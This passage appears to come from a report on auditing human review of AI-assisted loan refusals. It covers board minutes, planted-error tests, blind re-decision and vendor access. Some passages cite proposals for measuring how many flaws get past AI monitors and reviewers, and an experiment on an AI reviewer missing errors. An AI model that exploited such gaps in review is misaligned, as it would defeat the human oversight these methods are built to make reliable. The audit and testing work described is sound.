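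*The last departure.* The bad answer in the table describes a power without giving an example of anyone using it. A good answer includes a date, a case and a reason. The directors should then ask what happened to the officer, including whether he had to write more to lend to the bakery than his colleagues wrote to confirm refusals. The board should ask about recommended refusals and recommended loans separately, in case officers treat one kind as the hiring manager treated her reds.

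If nobody has overruled the software all year, it may have been right every time, but the directors have good reason to ask for a test.

A board can ask for the detection rate, the share of machine errors that officers catch. The approval rate is no substitute, because officers who catch most errors and officers who reject outputs at random can approve the same share of outputs. Management can estimate the detection rate by planting errors in the outputs officers review, so "we don't know yet, but we will by March" is an acceptable answer the first time the board asks.

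Directors can rely on management's assurance that officers review each refusal until they learn that the officers missed most of the planted errors. After that, relying on it is unsafe, and the directors need to be able to show what they did next, such as reducing the caseload, reassessing past refusals or telling applicants that software makes the decision. Corrs' *AI in the boardroom* suggests that being unable to explain how a company governed its AI may matter more than whether the resulting decision was correct. That is one law firm's reading of where the courts are heading, but it fits *Bekier*, in which the court asked what each person knew and did about it.

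### Two minutes of one decision

The board's own decisions need a record too. Suppose the lender's directors consider raising the threshold for small-business loans from 0.50 to 0.55, on the basis of an analysis that a language model largely wrote. The company secretary might produce this bare minute:

> The board considered an AI-assisted paper on the small-business lending threshold. After fully discussing the risks and benefits, it resolved to raise the threshold for firms with at least three years of accounts.

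Or she might produce this reasoned one:

> The credit director presented a paper that a language model had largely written. Her team had checked its figures against the loan ledger but had not tested its forecast. According to the model's analysis, a threshold of 0.55 would reduce annual losses by £1.2 million and lead to about 900 more refusals. The model recommended it for all firms. The board adopted 0.55 for firms with at least three years of accounts. It set the threshold at 0.50 for younger firms because the forecast for them rested on only 140 loans and the board has promised to support new businesses. Two directors would have raised the threshold for all firms because losses on younger firms doubled last year. The board will reconsider if losses on younger firms exceed 6% by June.

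Both minutes record the same decision. A stranger reading the bare one can't tell whether the exemption for young firms came from the model or from the directors, or whether anyone objected. Its phrase "a full discussion of the risks and benefits" would fit any decision the board has made. The reasoned minute lets the stranger see why the directors departed from the model's analysis without reading that analysis. The stranger can also check whether the forecast rested on 140 loans, and infer that a forecast based on 5,000 might have led to a different decision.

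The board can agree with the model and still produce a good minute. If it had raised the threshold for everyone, the minute could record that a director asked about young firms, that the credit director's team produced results for 4,000 of them, and that those results persuaded the board.

Neither minute proves what happened in the room. A secretary can tidy up a confused conversation, and she may now use a language model to draft the minutes from a transcript. Bell lists invented and biased content among the risks. A model might record a sensible reason that no director gave, so the directors should check the reasons in a draft against their own notes before they approve it.

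### Paperwork and coached answers

Lawyers have good reason to warn boards that detailed records also carry risks. Skadden (2026) points out that AI transcripts and minutes can create detailed records of confidential discussions, which a company may have to hand over in a lawsuit. A director's exchanges with a chatbot generally lack the protection that covers her conversations with a lawyer. NACD, the US association of company directors, adds that automated transcripts may discourage directors from challenging management. That would damage the judgement the record was meant to document, and Bell quotes a lawyer who considers this loss of frankness "arguably the biggest risk of all".

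These objections apply much more to transcripts than to reasons. Bell notes that minutes should cover the key points of a discussion and the broad reasons for a decision, but need not report the whole debate or each director's contribution. The reasoned minute fits on half a page and names no director. It does record that the board had thin evidence on young firms, and if those loans go bad, a shareholder's lawyer will quote that sentence. But the lender's lawyer can use the same sentence to show that the directors noticed the weakness and set a date to look again, which she could not show from the bare minute. Strine (2024), in *Minutes Are Worth the Minutes*, argues that good documentation both improves a board's deliberations and reduces its legal risk. As Delaware's former chief justice, he knows how judges read minutes, but his view is based on experience rather than measurement.

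Paperwork is a more serious problem below the board. If the lender refuses 30,000 applications a year and officers spend five minutes writing reasons for each, the notes take 2,500 hours. Officers under pressure will soon use a stock paragraph. The board's questions take far less time because they need only a sample, and reviewing twenty files at half an hour each takes ten hours. The lender still needs some record of every refusal, but it could ask officers for one line naming the document that mattered most and use the time saved to test whether they read that document.

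Managers will also learn the four questions and prepare their staff for them. The board can make this harder by drawing the file on the day of the meeting, though a well-coached officer may still talk convincingly about a case he barely examined. The directors should therefore give more weight to answers they can check elsewhere. Rehearsal won't raise the number of planted errors caught from 9 out of 60 to 41, provided that the officers can't recognise the planted cases and someone independent does the counting.

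Some coaching may even help, because an officer who expects to be asked "what would have changed it?" may start asking himself that before he confirms a refusal. But if managers know that the board always asks for a recent example of officers departing from the output, they may encourage officers to overturn an occasional harmless recommendation to have one to report. The directors should avoid setting a target for departures, and should ask whether the last few were right.

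## How an auditor can test whether review is real

Financial auditors have dealt with a similar problem for years. A finance director looks over the monthly figures before they go into a company's accounts and signs a sheet to confirm that she has done so. The auditor must judge whether the director's review would have caught a serious mistake. The lender's internal auditor has much the same evidence, an officer's name and the time 14:06.

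### What a signature is worth to an auditor

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the US. Its 2010 inspections covered 309 audits of both a company's accounts and its internal controls. In 46 of them, the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the controls. Over the next few years, inspectors often found that auditors had not properly tested reviews by managers. The PCAOB's staff responded with an alert, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013), which warns that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works.

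The auditor should find out how the reviewer investigated anything unusual, what she concluded and whether she corrected it. In the alert's example, the controller at each of a company's four branches compares expenses with the forecast and last year's figures, and investigates any difference above a set amount. The auditor obtains the figures the controller used, repeats the comparison and checks whether it identifies the same differences. The auditor also asks whether the set amount is low enough to catch an error that matters. The lender's auditor should ask a similar question about the loan officers' instructions. If officers have to open bank statements only for loans above £50,000, even a conscientious officer could miss the bank's mistake in the workshop's overdraft record.

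The alert gives the staff's views and is not a rule, but the PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* still listed it in December 2025. The binding standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people about the control, watching them perform it, inspecting documents and repeating the check. Asking alone is never sufficient. Amendments that take effect in December 2026 do not change this ranking.

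Auditors can't conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts, so they have to test it directly. Similarly, a low number of complaints doesn't show that a lender reviews decisions carefully, because the model may be accurate or applicants may be too discouraged to complain.

These standards protect financial statements, so they don't oblige anyone to test loan refusals this way. Bank regulators' idea of "effective challenge" is more relevant. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued jointly to replace guidance from 2011, defines this as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes. They need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation for others to act on their findings.

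Effective challenge is directed at the model, as when someone asks why it penalises young firms. The officer who reviews the workshop's application is checking one of the model's outputs, but needs the same three things, and an auditor can look for them before testing any decisions. The guidance is not enforceable, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including generative ones. For now, a bank whose language model drafts refusal memos has to work out its own method.

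The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, expects organisations to log each override with the reason, document how they choose cases for testing, and give the people who review AI decisions a manageable caseload. It also suggests, as an option, "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. This goes further than the override log, which can't show whether reviewers thought about the outputs they accepted.

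### Choosing which decisions to test

Suppose the lender also uses its software for overdrafts and credit cards, and the software now produces 50,000 outputs a month. It recommends lending in 40,000 cases and refusing in 10,000. Officers override 300 outputs in total.

The auditor should sample recommended refusals and recommended loans separately, in case officers neglect one kind as the hiring manager did, and then take another sample of the overrides. A random sample of 200 cases from the whole list would include about 40 recommended refusals and perhaps one override, too few to learn much about either.

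The auditor has to choose files at random within each group. The PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, lets auditors select suspicious items but not project the results to the rest. The workshop's complaint is a good reason to open its file, but the auditor can't tell from that file alone how often officers make the same mistake.

The auditor also has to find out which outputs reach a person. Many institutions send reviewers only the outputs that the software marks as uncertain. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested how much such a rule depends on the software's settings. She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable versions of the instructions and output format. The versions were about equally accurate (68.2% to 70.3%). But a rule referring every output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a human would have referred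 between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the version.

At the lender, that would be the difference between 450 and 20,500 outputs a month. Part of the variation came from how Yorke extracted the scores, and she didn't observe any reviewers. Still, a lender could change an instruction to its software for an unrelated reason and remove most of its outputs from review without anyone deciding to.

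An auditor who plants errors only among the outputs that officers see would miss the errors that never reach an officer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) is about AI companies that leave more of their work and its review to AI. It proposes that they plant flaws across everything their AI systems do and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the people. If the lender's officers see only a fifth of the wrong outputs and catch half of those, the lender catches one in ten.

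The proposal would also measure the time from an AI system's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the repair. More simply, the lender's auditor can compare when the officer approved the decision with when the refusal letter went out. If the letter went out first, nobody reviewed the decision before it took effect.

### Rebuilding a decision from its record

To test whether the lender can explain a refusal, the auditor collects everything that existed when the officer approved it, including the data the model received, the model's version and output, the officer's dated notes and the system's log of documents he opened. A colleague who hasn't spoken to the officer then tries to write down why the lender refused. She waits until she has finished before comparing her account with the refusal letter and questioning the officer.

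Applied to the signature file, this method would produce one sentence stating that the application scored below 0.50. But if the letter to the workshop cited an expiring contract, the auditor would want to know where that reason came from. The method takes little effort and is good at finding missing records, letters that contradict the file, and reasons that someone added later.

But it tests the record, which can be too thin or too polished to show what the officer thought. The auditor can't solve this by reading more files. Five hundred tidy notes from the same template show only that officers use the template, and under the PCAOB standard, more evidence of the same type doesn't make up for its poor quality.

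The method resembles a walkthrough, in which financial auditors follow a transaction from its start to the company's accounts and question staff along the way. Courts have used something similar on decisions involving software. The Amsterdam judges searched Uber's account of its reviews for any sign that its team had talked to the drivers.

### Deciding again without the output

Re-performance means an auditor repeats a check independently of the person who first made it. For the workshop, she would give a second officer the bank statements, accounts and application, but hide the score, the recommendation, the first officer's notes and the result. He would decide whether to lend and write down his reasons. If he saw the score of 0.31 first, it could influence him as much as it influenced his colleague.

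Hiding the output takes some work, because even a phrase such as "despite the low score" in an email reveals it. Someone also has to remove documents that arrived after the original decision, such as a renewal signed the next month, because they give the second officer information the first didn't have.

When the second officer disagrees with the original decision, either officer may be right. The auditor should therefore have two officers decide each case blind and separately, and a third settle any differences. She should also record how often the two blind officers disagree. If they disagree on 10 files in 100, a difference of 12 in 100 between their decisions and the original ones means little.

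Agreement can also be misleading, because when an output is correct, Ben, who signs without looking, will reach the same result as a colleague who spends half an hour on the file. Re-performance ranks highest in the PCAOB's list because a financial auditor usually repeats the steps of the review as well as checking its result. The lender's auditor can do this when an officer has recorded his steps. If he wrote that the workshop's cash would cover half the repayments without the contract, she can repeat that calculation from the bank statements. She can also check the log to see whether he opened the statements.

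Financial auditors routinely use re-performance. Experiments on AI advice often include something similar, a group of people who decide without the machine, as in the study of meal substitutions. But those researchers compared the average accuracy of groups and did not re-examine an employee's past decisions.

### Comparing overrides with errors

Re-performance also gives the lender an estimate of how many outputs are wrong, which it needs to interpret its 300 overrides. Suppose the auditor draws 200 recommended refusals and 200 recommended loans, and the blind officers find that 24 of the refusals (12%) and 4 of the loans (2%) were wrong.

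The two groups differ in size, so she can't simply average these figures. 12% of the month's 10,000 refusals is 1,200 wrong outputs, and 2% of the 40,000 loans is another 800. An estimated 2,000 of the 50,000 outputs, or 4%, are therefore wrong.

Officers overrode 300 outputs. Even if every override corrected an error, they caught only 300 of an estimated 2,000 errors, or 15%. If that estimate is right, the auditor can tell without testing any officer that at least 85% of the errors got through.

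With samples of this size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,100 to 2,900, so the most that officers could have caught lies between 10% and 27%. The lender also has to define "wrong". Here it means an output that conflicts with the documents or with the lender's lending policy. The definition doesn't depend on repayment, because the lender never learns whether the firms it refused would have repaid, and a loan that later goes bad may have been a sensible decision.

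The auditor can get a closer estimate than the 15% ceiling by examining a sample of the overrides. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking the quality of overrides as one way to find out whether review is substantive. If only a third of the lender's overrides were right, officers caught about 100 errors, or 5% of the total. They would have caught about 12 by overriding the same number of outputs at random.

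If the lender saves money by having a second AI model estimate the error rate, the estimate may be too low, because both models can make the same mistakes. In Yorke's experiment, all eight versions answered 1,199 of the questions, and on 191 of those they all chose the same topic and disagreed with the human coders. A lender that used agreement between models as its standard would count such outputs as correct. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all the versions agreed, the measured accuracy of her main version rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although she hadn't changed any answers. The human coders may sometimes have been wrong too, but their errors didn't come from the same model.

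An auditor could also count errors as they come to light. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for samples of AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects turned up later, how serious each defect was, and how long it took to find. This works better for software, which may crash, than for refused loans, where the lender seldom hears about its mistakes.

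The comparison as a whole therefore remains more a proposal than an established audit of AI-assisted decisions. Poland's job centres had a well-known override rate but no independent estimate of how many profiles were wrong, so nobody could calculate the ceiling.

### Planting wrong outputs

To measure the detection rate directly, the auditor takes 200 closed files whose correct answers she has established. She replaces the output in 100 of them with one that the documents contradict, and leaves the correct output in the rest. Both groups have the same mix of scores and recommendations, so an officer can't tell them apart without looking at the facts. She spreads the files through the ordinary queue over a month. They make up 0.4% of that month's work, and the system stops each test decision before anyone acts on it.

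Suppose officers reject 12 of the 100 wrong outputs and 3 of the 100 correct ones. They have caught 12% of the errors (95% interval about 7% to 20%) and missed the other 88%. If officers ignored the facts, they would reject both groups at about the same rate, and a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. So some officers are doing more than approving whatever they receive, though one careful officer could account for most of the 12 correct rejections.

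The auditor should then compare the test with ordinary work, using the estimate of 2,000 wrong and 48,000 correct outputs a month:

| | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Total overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every override is right | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Officers override at random | 12 | 288 | 300 |
| Officers behave as they did in the test | 240 | 1,440 | 1,680 |
| Officers favour wrong outputs four to one, as in the test, but override only 300 | 43 | 257 | 300 |

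At the rates in the test, officers would override 1,680 outputs a month, more than five times as many as they actually do. Sampling error can't easily explain the gap. Even if they reject only 1% of correct outputs, near the bottom of the plausible range, that alone would produce 480 overrides. The officers may have recognised the test and become more suspicious, or the closed files may have looked odd. If their ordinary work resembles the last row, they catch about 2% of errors rather than the 12% measured in the test.

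People may work differently when they know they are being watched, a limitation the PCAOB also notes in observation as a form of evidence. The lender should tell officers that it plants errors during the year, but not when or in which files. The auditor can vary the timing and type of the errors, following the PCAOB's advice to make testing unpredictable. She can also watch the override rate, since a jump during the test probably means the officers have noticed it.

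Officers might also respond by rejecting anything unusual in case it is a planted error. A lender that rewards officers only for catching planted errors would encourage this. An auditor can detect it by checking whether officers start rejecting more of the correct outputs in the test.

The auditor should record which documents officers opened in each test case, because an officer can miss an error by not looking or by looking and not understanding. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested which of these explained the errors missed by an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked drafts containing one wrong figure, such as a number from another company, and could look up a limited number of lines in the source. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In a further experiment, it corrected the draft whenever it looked up a line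 that exposed the wrong figure, so its misses came from not looking up those lines.

This result doesn't carry over directly to loan officers, because people may well open the right page and still overlook a mistake. But if the log shows that the officers never opened the bank statements in 80 of the 88 cases they missed, a course on interpreting bank statements won't help much.

The same experiment also shows why an officer might reasonably skip the check. It counted each look-up as three minutes and an undetected error as ten hours. Nine look-ups therefore take 27 minutes, and checking everything saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The lender's outputs are wrong 4% of the time, so on these figures the lender would lose time by checking every line. However, much of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the workshop's owner, and the lender's calculation may leave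 that out.

Researchers have planted errors in AI advice many times, including in the trials with radiologists and physicians. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but they changed their own ratings in only 21% of instances with planted errors and 17% of those with correct ratings. If a loan officer writes "score seems low?" in the margin and then confirms the refusal, the auditor should count the error as missed, because the officer's doubt didn't help the applicant.

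These were experiments, and the participants knew they were taking part in research. The ICO's mystery shopping would bring the method into ordinary work.

The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time, and that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works. The officers caught twelve errors out of a hundred, which is enough for the auditor to tell the board that it can't rely on this review to stop errors. If they had caught 95, she would still want to know whether they do as well with other kinds of errors.

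### Changing the fact behind a stated reason

The seeded test measures whether officers reject wrong outputs. It can't show why they refuse loans, because nobody asked for their reasons or checked them. An officer might have caught some of the planted errors because the loan amount looked odd, while his refusal letters always cite weak cash flow. Even if officers caught every planted error, their letters could still give false reasons.

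To test the lender's reasons, the auditor has to change the facts behind them. Suppose she finds 40 refusals that the lender explained by an expiring contract, as it did with the workshop. She makes two copies of each file, one unchanged and one with a signed renewal and a cash forecast that accounts for it. She runs both through the model again, so that the renewal can affect the score as well as the officer's reading of the file. Then she assigns the copies at random to officers who have not seen the originals, so that no officer gets both copies of a file.

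If officers refuse 36 of the 40 unchanged files but only 10 of the files with a renewal, the contract is a real reason for refusals in this office. If they refuse 36 of the unchanged files and 34 of those with a renewal, the contract hardly matters, and the lender has been giving applicants a reason that had little effect on its decisions.

In a third set of copies, the auditor can change something the letters never mention, such as the applicant's age or neighbourhood. If that changes the results, she has found an unstated reason. She would not find it by reading the letters or by asking officers, who may sincerely believe they considered only the contract.

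The method has two limits. The officer who refused the workshop would recognise its file, so other officers have to decide the copies. The result therefore shows how the office treats such cases, but not what that officer considered at 14:06. For that, the auditor still needs evidence from the time, such as his letter asking the bank to correct the overdraft record. A changed file also has to be consistent. If it contains a renewed contract alongside the old forecast that sales will collapse in three months, officers may refuse because the file looks suspicious.

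If a refusal has two sufficient reasons, such as a bankruptcy and the contract, the auditor has to remove both. She must also allow for random variation. In Yorke's experiment, two runs of the same model with the same instructions disagreed on 2.78% of answers on average. Officers' decisions vary too, so the unchanged copies are essential.

Researchers use a similar method when they send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They have also used it to test AI models, as in the tests with invented loan applications, and people deciding with AI advice, as in the experiment on mental health emergencies. An audit of refusal letters would apply the same comparison to the reasons an institution gives in its own name.

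### When the vendor holds the evidence

If the lender bought its software, the vendor holds some of the evidence, which may include the test reports, the record of which version produced the 0.31, and even the log of what the officer opened. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand how the product works, validate it and monitor its results.

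Much of the auditor's work doesn't require trade secrets. A second officer can reassess the workshop from its bank statements without knowing anything about the model. The lender can plant errors if it controls the screen where officers see outputs. It can also test the vendor's system by running closed files with known answers through it.

Changing a fact is harder, because the auditor has to run the altered file through the same version of the model that produced the original output. If the vendor replaced that version in June, a new score for a case from May may reflect the update instead of the changed fact. The lender should negotiate access before it buys the system, because it will have much less bargaining power once it depends on the product. Its contract with the vendor should guarantee the inputs and version number for every output, a way to run test cases, and notice before a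 version is withdrawn.

A vendor might instead offer a report that claims 94% accuracy on "a representative portfolio" it won't identify, with a disclaimer on the last page. The auditor can't tell whether that portfolio contained any four-person joineries. The PCAOB's standard on evidence requires her to consider how the disclaimer and the missing details affect the report's reliability. She can generally place more trust in evidence she obtains directly, such as the results from the lender's own closed files.

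Sometimes the vendor also supplies the reviewers. The ICO expects an organisation that outsources human review to check that it happens at the right stage and as instructed. A monthly certificate that staff reviewed every case is only the vendor's own assurance, so the lender should be able to plant errors in the vendor's queue without saying which cases are tests.

Regulators may want this evidence too. US insurance regulators' model bulletin says they may request material including descriptions of AI systems, the origins of their data, and records of validation and audits, according to *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* in Insurance Thought Leadership. Its author, Arthurs, promotes his own method for governing such decisions. An insurer will find it hard to produce this material if only its vendor has it.

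When a vendor refuses access, the auditor should report what she could not test. If the scope of an audit of internal controls is restricted, a financial auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. The lender's internal auditor can't withdraw from the company, but she can tell the board that officers' reviews are untested, or that nobody at the lender can establish what produced the scores.

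### The people whose cases are used

A planted refusal is safe only if it can't reach an applicant. If the auditor used the workshop's live application and the mechanism for stopping test decisions failed, the owner could lose a £40,000 loan because of a test she didn't know about. Even if the mechanism worked, the test might delay her answer until after she had to pay a supplier. Using closed cases or invented applicants avoids both risks. If the auditor needs a live case, the lender should decide the real application separately and on time.

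The auditor has to keep the test copies separate from the real records. Suppose she adds another firm's debts to a copy of the workshop's file to see whether an officer notices. If that copy gets into the main database, next year's model may score the workshop on debts it doesn't owe, or the lender may pass them to a credit agency. Someone has to delete the copies and confirm that the original records haven't changed.

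Bank statements show private details such as medical payments, family transfers and whom a business depends on. The lender needs a lawful basis for using them in a test, and should give the test team only what the test requires. Removing the owner's name may not disguise a joinery with four employees and one very large customer, particularly from officers who work in the same town.

The officers also need protection from being judged on too few cases. An officer who sees five planted errors and normally catches 12% of them has a 53% chance of missing all five. One who normally catches half of them still has a 3% chance. Managers shouldn't rank or dismiss people on such results. They can use the results to find out whether the office as a whole has enough time, and whether certain kinds of error get through everywhere.

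The tests will also uncover real mistakes. In the worked example, the blind officers found 24 wrong recommendations among the 200 refusals they examined. The lender should reopen every one of the 24 that its officers had confirmed and contact the applicants, even though they never complained. It also has reason to believe that about 1,200 of the month's recommended refusals were wrong and that officers corrected at most 300 of them, so apologising to the people in the sample isn't enough.
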